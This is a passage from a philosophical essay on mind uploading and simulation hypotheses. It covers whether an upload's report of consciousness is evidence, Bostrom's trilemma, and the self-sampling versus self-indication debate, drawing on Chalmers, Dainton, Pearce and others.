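Wang anticipates the objection that brains replace their own materials without the person dying. He answers that a living brain maintains its own organisation as it does so, whereas surgeons impose a new one from outside. If the devices interfered with the brain's self-repair, that difference would be relevant. But a surgeon who implanted living neurons from a dish would also be intervening from outside, and Wang doesn't explain how to tell when a change has gone too far.

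### Why an upload's report can't settle the question

Asking an upload whether it is conscious might not settle the question. Özkural discusses an argument from the computer scientist Marvin Minsky. A faithful simulation of a brain would say that it was conscious, and Minsky asks why we should think it was lying. Özkural finds this quite convincing, but replies that experience might accompany the brain's electrical signals and still be physically distinct from them. A copy of the signals could then produce the words without the experience.

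The upload also wouldn't have to lie. A lie requires an intention to deceive, and the program would simply produce the sentence that the original brain would have produced. If the copy is accurate, it will say "I'm conscious" whether or not it has any experience. In terms of probability, if *R* is the report and *E* is the claim that the upload has experience, then

P(*E* given *R*) / P(not *E* given *R*) = [P(*R* given *E*) / P(*R* given not *E*)] × P(*E*) / P(not *E*).

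The fraction in square brackets is 1, because the upload is equally likely to give this report whether or not it is conscious. Someone who gave the upload a 40% chance of being conscious before it spoke should therefore still give it 40% afterwards. Reports from a million contented uploads would also add no evidence, since every accurate copy would say what its original would have said.

The upload's report can help show whether the copy is faulty. If the upload forgot its children's names, or complained that everything looked grey, the copying had probably gone wrong. A normal report is also evidence against any theory that predicted an abnormal one. Roger Penrose thinks that consciousness depends on physical processes that no computer can simulate, so an emulation that talked and reasoned exactly like its original would be strong evidence against his view. Sandberg and Bostrom say that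 enough apparent success would be persuasive evidence for multiple realisability. They are right about theories like Penrose's, but IIT, Lerchner and most biological naturalists allow an upload to behave normally without any experience, so its success wouldn't count against them.

Susan Schneider and Edwin Turner proposed a test for AI systems that is meant to avoid a similar problem. Researchers would keep a system from learning what people say about consciousness, then see whether it grasped ideas such as a mind leaving its body. An upload can't take this test because it inherits everything its original had heard and thought about consciousness. Even an emulated infant raised without such talk would have inherited the brain organisation that leads people to come up with these ideas.

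### Choosing without knowing

Someone offered a destructive upload has to compare the life they would give up with a life they might not get. Let *L* be the value of their remaining biological life, *U* the value of life as an upload if it goes as they hope, and *p* the chance that it does. If an upload without experience has no value to them, uploading is the better bet only if

*pU* > *L*.

A healthy person with 40 good years left, who could expect 400 as an upload, should accept only if *p* is above 10%. For a patient with six months left, the threshold is about 0.1%. In both cases, *p* is the probability that the upload is a subject, has experiences close enough to the original's, and continues the original person's life. A 41% chance of escaping the first four objections would drop to about 20% for someone who saw only a 50% chance that the upload continues that life.

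The rule becomes harder to accept when the promised life is very long. If an upload could run for a million years, the healthy person should accept at any chance above 0.004%, but many people wouldn't give up 40 good years for odds like that. The reasoning resembles Pascal's wager, in which the possibility of an infinite reward outweighs any finite sacrifice. The philosopher Nicholas Agar uses a similar wager against uploading. He argues that even people who think uploads would probably be conscious should refuse, because by the time uploading is possible, medicine may offer them a very long biological life without the risk. In the formula, *L* then grows along with *U*. His argument is much weaker for someone medicine can't help.

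The formula also assumes that the worst outcome is no experience at all. If hosting is true and matching is false, the emulation could host a subject whose experiences are worse than the original's. An imperfect emulation might be in pain or badly confused, and a fault in the part of the model that controls speech could stop it from saying so. Even an accurate emulation could be unhappy in a poor simulation of the world. Sandberg and Bostrom think surroundings good enough for testing an emulation might feel confining to a person who had to live in them.

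If the scan left the brain intact, the original person would lose nothing even if the upload had no experience. But an upload that did have experience would remember agreeing to the scan and might have expected to wake up in the original body.

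## What follows for simulation hypotheses

If software can host a subject, we might already be software ourselves. The best-known argument for taking this possibility seriously relies on the level assumption, as uploading does. But while someone considering an upload can't check beforehand whether it would have experiences, each of us already knows that we have them. People disagree about how much this knowledge tells us about the level assumption.

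### Bostrom's argument

Bostrom (2003), in *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, doesn't argue that we live in a simulation. He argues that at least one of three claims is true:

1. Almost no civilisations at our level reach a "posthuman" stage, at which they would have most of the technology that physics allows.
2. Almost no posthuman civilisations run many ancestor-simulations, which are detailed simulations of the mental lives of people like their forebears.
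3. Almost all people with experiences like ours live in simulations.

Let *f*ₚ be the fraction of civilisations that reach the posthuman stage, *f*ᵢ the fraction of those that are interested in running ancestor-simulations, and *N* the average number that each interested civilisation runs. If each simulation contains as many people as an average civilisation had before it became posthuman, the fraction of people who live in simulations is

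*f*ₛᵢₘ = *f*ₚ*f*ᵢ*N* / (*f*ₚ*f*ᵢ*N* + 1).

The 1 stands for each civilisation's original, unsimulated history. Suppose one civilisation in 100 becomes posthuman, one in 100 of those is interested, and each interested civilisation runs a billion simulations. Then *f*ₚ*f*ᵢ*N* is 100,000, and all but about one person in 100,000 lives in a simulation. Because *N* could be enormous, the fraction stays close to 1 unless *f*ₚ or *f*ᵢ is close to zero.

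Bostrom then adds a principle of indifference. If you know that a fraction *x* of people live in simulations, and you have no information about whether you are one of them, your confidence that you are should be *x*. In his analogy, if 30% of people have a genetic sequence with no noticeable effects and you haven't been tested, you should be 30% confident that you have it. Given how little we know, he suggests dividing our confidence roughly evenly among the three claims.

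All this depends on a premise that he calls substrate independence and takes as given. He assumes only that copying a brain's computational structure in enough detail, perhaps at the level of individual synapses, would produce experience, not that this is necessarily true or that a machine would be conscious merely because it behaved like a person. He also accepts that neurotransmitters and growth factors affect experience, but assumes that they do so only by influencing the brain's computations.

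Chalmers's *Online Appendices for Reality+*, which accompany his book on virtual worlds, question this setup. He calls anything that would prevent most beings like us from living in simulations a "sim blocker". Bostrom's first two claims are sim blockers, and so is the claim that simulated people can't be conscious. Chalmers finds it arbitrary to list extinction in the conclusion while ruling out unconscious simulations by assumption. He also notes that the formula leaves out unsimulated people and robots who live after the posthuman stage and have experiences like ours. In his version, we should be confident that either we live in a simulation or there is some sim blocker. If the level assumption is false, that is one way we might not be living in a simulation.

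### How the level of detail affects the cost

Bostrom estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁷ operations a second, and that simulating all 100 billion people who have ever lived would take between 10³³ and 10³⁶ operations. His figures multiply to about ten times that, but the difference doesn't affect his argument, because he thinks a computer with the mass of a large planet could perform 10⁴² operations a second.

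He expects simulating the rest of the world to take little computing power, since simulators only have to stop people from noticing irregularities. They could leave out the inside of the Earth and fill in microscopic detail whenever someone looked through an electron microscope. If someone did notice a mistake, the simulators could edit that person's memory, or go back a few seconds and try again.

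The computing power needed to simulate the brains depends heavily on how detailed they have to be. The table combines Bostrom's planet-sized computer with Sandberg and Bostrom's later estimates for brain emulation.

| Finest detail in each brain | Operations per second for one brain | Time to simulate every human life so far |
|---|---|---|
| Spikes of individual neurons | 10¹⁸ | 0.00015 seconds |
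| Voltages and ion channels | 10²² | 1.5 seconds |
| Transmitters and products of metabolism | 10²⁵ | 25 minutes |
| Where protein complexes are in the cell | 10³⁰ | 5 years |
| Individual molecules | 10⁴³ | 50 trillion years |

Evidence that the brain's higher-level processes depend on lower-level details is less of a problem for Bostrom's simulation argument than for someone who hopes to upload their mind this century. Even if simulators had to track protein complexes, one planet-sized computer could run about 200 complete human histories in a thousand years. The argument is in trouble only if experience depends on individual molecules, because running a single brain in real time would then take ten such computers.

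### Software people and people with brains

*Innocence Lost* (Dainton, 2002) distinguishes two ways of simulating a person's experience. In a soft simulation, a computer produces the experience by running a program. In a hard simulation, a brain produces it, and a computer or a drug controls what the person seems to see, do and remember. Only soft simulations need the level assumption. Almost everyone accepts that a brain can have experiences, and dreams show that it can have them without a matching world outside.

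Dainton argues that hard simulations could be common enough to make us doubt where we are. The six billion people alive in 2002 lived through about 2 × 10¹² days of experience that year. Suppose future people can take day-long trips to a simulated 2002, with false memories that make them believe they live there. If everyone in 10,000 generations of ten billion people takes one trip, there will be 10¹⁴ simulated days, about 50 for every original one. Someone who seems to be living through a day in 2002 would then have only about one chance in 50 of really being there.

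This calculation depends heavily on which years the travellers choose. If they spread their trips evenly over 1,000 years, there would be only one simulated day for every 20 original days in 2002. Dainton also considers a much longer future, with a million generations of 100 billion people, in which simulated days would still be in the majority.

Godfrey-Smith objects that simulations with biological brains would take a lot of resources, because someone has to feed the brains. He says simulated people need few resources only if they are conscious software on something like solar-powered computers. This is a good objection to warehouses of brains in vats, but Dainton's travellers have bodies and would need to eat anyway. Still, people can copy software far more easily than they can arrange trips for billions of brains. In *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously*, Chalmers (2024) agrees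 that the statistical argument mainly supports what he calls the pure simulation hypothesis, in which our brains are part of the simulation.

### Two ways to count yourself

Suppose you know that there are 1,000 simulated people for every unsimulated one. If the level assumption is true, the simulated people have experiences like ours, and if it is false, they have none. You think the assumption has a probability of 0.2. How confident should you be that you live in a simulation?

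According to Chalmers's appendices, your confidence should equal the fraction of beings like you that you expect to live in simulations. If the level assumption is true, this fraction is 1,000/1,001. If it is false, the fraction is zero, because the simulated people have no experiences and so are not like you. The answer is

0.2 × 1,000/1,001 + 0.8 × 0 ≈ 0.2.

On this view, the fact that you are conscious is no evidence for the level assumption, because there would have been conscious people either way. This fits Bostrom's self-sampling assumption, the rule that you should reason as if you were chosen at random from the observers who actually exist. The rule helps you work out which observer you are likely to be under each hypothesis, but it doesn't favour a hypothesis just because it contains more observers.

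The rival rule, the self-indication assumption, does favour such hypotheses. Under this rule, your existence supports a hypothesis in proportion to the number of observers it contains. For every unsimulated person, there are 1,001 observers if the level assumption is true and one if it is false, so the two hypotheses get weights of 0.2 × 1,001 = 200.2 and 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. The level assumption becomes 99.6% likely, and the chance that you live in a simulation is 200/201, or about 0.995.

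More generally, with a credence *p* and *N* simulated people for each unsimulated one, the first rule gives *pN*/(*N* + 1) and the second gives *pN*/(*pN* + 1).

| Credence in the level assumption | Self-sampling, 1,000 to one | Self-indication, 1,000 to one | Self-indication, a million to one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.799 | 0.999 | Above 0.999 |
| 0.2 | 0.200 | 0.995 | Above 0.999 |
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.909 | Above 0.999 |
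| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.500 | 0.999 |

Under self-sampling, your probability of being simulated can never be higher than your credence in the level assumption, that software can be conscious, so the debate about consciousness matters a great deal. Under self-indication, the debate hardly matters unless you are almost certain that the assumption is false. Someone with a credence of 0.2 in the assumption would change their answer more by switching rules than by raising that credence to 0.8.

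Many people find self-indication hard to accept because it settles scientific questions so easily. In Bostrom's example, physicists are about to run an experiment to decide between two theories of the universe, one of which implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. A philosopher who accepts self-indication tells them not to bother, because the theory with more observers is a trillion times more likely. Similarly, if the simulators doubled the number of programs they ran, you would have to become more confident that software can be conscious, although you had learned nothing about software or consciousness.

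One defense of the higher figure rests on the doubtful premise that you could have been any of the 1,001 people, simulated or not. On that premise, if the simulated people had no experience, you would have had only one chance in 1,001 of being conscious, so the fact that you are conscious would be strong evidence for the level assumption. But a program without experience isn't someone you could have been. A defender would have to explain in what sense your existence was uncertain to begin with, which is difficult.

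Self-sampling has its own problem, because you must decide which observers to count. Chalmers describes an argument that ants can't be conscious. If they were, nearly all conscious beings would be ants or something simpler, so it would be a remarkable coincidence that you are human. Similar reasoning could count against conscious software. Suppose that the 1,000 simulated people all live as wizards, and that you reason as if you were a random member of all conscious beings. If the level assumption were true, you would have only one chance in 1,001 of living an ordinary life. Since you do, your credence in the assumption should fall from 0.2 to about 0.00025. If you count only people whose experiences resemble yours, it doesn't fall. Self-indication avoids the problem because the larger number of observers cancels out the smaller chance of being one of the ordinary ones.

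Chalmers doubts that we should expect to be typical of all conscious beings, and points out that the simulation argument involves comparing ourselves only with beings whose experiences are like ours. This is a reasonable way to avoid the conclusion about ants, but it doesn't settle whether to prefer self-sampling or self-indication.

### Whether we have evidence that we are not simulated

Both rules assume that you have no special information about which person you are. Weatherson (2003) argues in *Are You a Sim?* that Bostrom's principle is false if it covers properties you have such information about, because you should then go by that information instead of the proportions. Some philosophers think that unsimulated people do have such information. They say that a person who sees a real desk has the desk itself as evidence, while her simulated twin has only the experience of seeming to see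 one.

Chalmers replies with an example about zoos. Suppose you know that nine out of ten zebras in zoos are perfect holograms, and you are looking at a real one. Even though it is real, you should be 90% confident that it is a hologram. Similarly, if you know that most people with your experiences live in simulations, seeing a desk can't justify confidence that you don't. This answers the objection for anyone who already accepts that the simulated people are conscious. If they aren't conscious, you have evidence that they don't, because you are having an experience.

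### Simulations inside simulations

If simulated people develop powerful computers, they might run ancestor-simulations of their own. In Bostrom's view, if we ever ran such simulations, we would have strong evidence against his first two claims and should conclude that we live in a simulation. We should also suspect that our simulators live in one. Since virtual machines can run inside one another, there could be many layers of simulation, with one unsimulated civilisation at the bottom.

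For a functionalist, adding a layer requires no new assumption about hosting or matching, as long as the new layer is faithful. The new layer may even copy brains more accurately than the first did. If the first simulators modelled neurons but left out the molecules inside them, the brains in their world would have no molecular detail, so a second simulation could copy them exactly.

A stack requires a mild form of coexistence, because the simulated simulators and the people in their simulation must all be conscious in the same physical computer at the bottom. But the simulators aren't parts of the people they simulate, because the simulators' brains and their computer are separate in the simulated world. A stack therefore doesn't require one subject to be made out of others, as a nation with a mind of its own would be.

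Someone who thinks a subject needs many parts active at the same time has more reason to worry, because each extra layer spreads a moment of experience over a longer time. In HedWeb's *Objections*, Pearce raises a similar worry, that a computation taking thousands of years would not feel the same as one taking milliseconds.

If simulations are nested, the computers of the civilisation at the bottom level have to run all of them. At Bostrom's highest estimate, simulating ten billion people takes 10²⁷ operations a second, so a planet-sized computer could run 10¹⁵ populations of that size in real time. But if one of those populations built a planet-sized computer and used it fully, simulating that computer would take the original computer's entire capacity. The simulators couldn't easily take shortcuts, because Bostrom thinks they would have to simulate computers down to their individual logic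 elements, since people can check the results. If every simulated operation took 50 real ones, each second in the simulation would take at least 50 seconds outside.

The people in a simulation wouldn't notice if the simulators ran it slowly. The simulators could also switch it off. Bostrom suggests that if simulating a posthuman civilisation takes too much computing power, we should expect our simulation to end when we are about to become one. Adding layers doesn't increase the number of people a machine can support. A computer that could run 10²⁵ brains directly could run only 2 × 10²³ through an extra layer that multiplied the work by 50.

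These calculations assume that the simulators' universe resembles ours. The physicist Max Tegmark objects that we know essentially nothing about the computing resources of a universe that contains our own. Chalmers replies that if our world can support simulations, any world that contains ours can support them too. But a simulated world might only appear to have room for powerful computers. Fabien Besnard and Jonathan Birch have argued that if we live in a simulation, our evidence about computing power may be misleading, which would undermine the argument for thinking we do. Birch, in *On the simulation argument and selective skepticism*, also notes that Bostrom's argument for indifference is independent of his argument for the three claims.

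Chalmers answers that we probably live in a simulation whether or not our evidence about computing power is badly misleading. If it is, a simulation is the most likely explanation, and if it isn't, the original argument works. The second case still assumes there is no sim blocker, so the reply won't persuade anyone who doubts that software can be conscious.

### Rejecting all three of Bostrom's claims

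Bostrom says that at least one of his three claims must be true, but Dainton points out that this holds only for people who share Bostrom's view of the mind. Someone who thinks software can't be conscious can expect our descendants to survive and run huge numbers of ancestor-simulations, and still deny that most people with experiences like ours live in simulations, because on that view the simulated people wouldn't have any experiences.

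Pearce thinks intelligent life will probably survive, because people will soon settle other worlds and no single catastrophe could then kill everyone. He accepts that some of our descendants might run ancestor-simulations, but he says there is no evidence that the simulated people would be conscious, and he thinks it exceedingly unlikely that we are simulated. If a moment of experience is a quantum-coherent state, as he proposes, no program could reproduce it.

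Summers and Arvan (2021), in *Two New Doubts About Simulation Arguments*, reach a similar conclusion without relying on quantum coherence. They consider panpsychism and a related view, panqualityism, which holds that qualities such as redness exist throughout the physical world whether or not anyone experiences them. On either view, experience may depend on the brain's physical magnitudes themselves. Summers and Arvan compare a mercury thermometer with a digital simulation of one. The simulation can store a number for how far the mercury has expanded, but nothing in the computer expands. They suggest that a simulated brain might likewise store a number for redness without anything in the computer being red. If so, only real brains connected to a computer could live in a simulation.

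Summers and Arvan present this as a reason for doubt, and rightly accept that substrate independence might hold even if panpsychism is true. A computer is also made of physical things, so a panpsychist will say that its parts have experiential qualities too. The panpsychist needs a law about how these qualities combine into a subject, and that law could depend on organisation. Summers and Arvan's argument works only if the law depends on particular magnitudes, and they say that nobody knows enough physics or neuroscience to be sure that it does.

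Beisbart (2014) raises another objection in *Are We Sims?*. He accepts for the sake of argument that anything with the right structure is conscious, but denies that an ordinary computer has it. He imagines a computer that prints the state of a simulated system after every step. We can match each state of the computer, in order, with the simulated state it is about to print. But this matches only whole states, not the way parts of the computer affect one another with the way neurons do. A value in the computer may change because of an addition in a register and an instruction in the program, and nothing in the brain corresponds to the instruction.

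Beisbart adds that, described in ordinary physical terms, a computer simulating a brain is doing the same sort of thing as one simulating a galaxy. If the first is conscious, he sees no reason why the second shouldn't be. A functionalist can answer that the relevant difference is how the stored values depend on one another, which we can test by changing them one at a time. Matching the computer's states to the brain's by what the computer prints ignores these dependencies, so it understates the similarity between the two. This reply won't persuade someone who thinks consciousness requires the parts to act on one another directly. Beisbart leaves open whether a computer with a separate processor for each neuron would be conscious.

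Godfrey-Smith thinks simulators would need hardware of roughly this kind, with a physical version of the brain's electrical oscillations. Each simulated person would then take a lot of computing resources, so there are unlikely to be many of them. Chalmers replies that the parts of a computer, at a certain level of abstraction, really do affect one another in a pattern of oscillation rather than merely representing one. The disagreement is about whether that level is the one that matters. He also argues that simulators need only a brain that works as some human brain might have, not a perfect copy of an actual one.

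### Why anyone would simulate lives like ours

Some objections would apply even if software could be conscious. Pearce thinks an advanced civilisation would understand suffering too well to recreate it. He says that running an ancestor-simulation would mean recreating Auschwitz, slavery and torture, however harmless the phrase sounds. Every simulation also takes resources that the simulators could have used for a happier one. These points support Bostrom's second claim, so they don't count against his conclusion. Bostrom replies that most people think the human race's existence is good, and that moral disapproval alone wouldn't prevent ancestor-simulations, because virtually every advanced civilisation would also have to stop all its members from running them.

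Summers and Arvan argue that people who enter simulated worlds prefer magic and adventure to ordinary life, so few would choose lives as dull or painful as many of ours. This is persuasive about entertainment, but it overlooks other uses, such as the history lessons and research that Dainton mentions. Godfrey-Smith grants that we can't rule out a motive for such simulations, but thinks the simulation argument loses much of its force when it has to rely on "who knows why they'd do it?" That argument is supposed to show that our present understanding of the world gives us reason to think we might be in a simulation.

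Chalmers answers that simulators could have the same motives as people who run simulations today. Scientists, for example, might simulate many universes to see what different laws would produce. He also argues that a doubter should still take the hypothesis seriously. Someone who gives a 10% chance to conscious, humanlike simulations being possible and, independently, a 10% chance to simulators creating many of them should give a 1% chance to most beings like us living in simulations. Godfrey-Smith reports that Chalmers's own estimate is about 25%. The choice of rule matters here too. With 1,000 simulated people for each unsimulated one, self-indication would raise the doubter's 1% to 91%.

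### If the level assumption fails

How much the argument weakens depends on which part of the level assumption is false. If hosting is true but matching is false, simulated people would still outnumber unsimulated ones. The argument would need a looser idea of "experiences like ours", but its conclusion would be much the same.

If no software is conscious, soft simulations contain no conscious subjects, and anyone who has an experience can conclude that they are not software. Learning that our descendants will run a trillion soft ancestor-simulations would then not make us any more likely to be in one. We could still be in a hard simulation, such as one that uses artificial brains with a physical device for each neuron. The number of hard simulations would depend on how much the brains cost and what people want to do with them. The old sceptical worry that an evil demon or a mad scientist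 controls our senses would also remain, since it doesn't depend on how many simulated people there are.

If software can't be conscious, hard simulations would be lonelier than soft ones. Chalmers defends simulation realism, the view that if we live in a simulation, the tables and trees around us are real things made of digital processes. He argues that physics describes only the structure of the world, so a photon is whatever plays the role of a photon. But in *The Simulation Hypothesis* he doesn't extend this to minds. A simulated friend with the right structure might have no experience, even though structure can make a simulated table real. Summers and Arvan conclude that someone whose brain was connected to a simulation could be wrong about whether anyone around them had feelings, and so about many of their moral duties.

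Chalmers partly answers this worry by counting people instead of simulations. Suppose one simulation contains a billion conscious people, and a million others each contain one conscious person surrounded by zombies. A conscious person is still 1,000 times as likely to be in the shared simulation as in all the others combined. But if software can't be conscious, the shared simulation would need a billion brains, and simulators who wanted to save money would have a reason to connect only a few and run everyone else as software.
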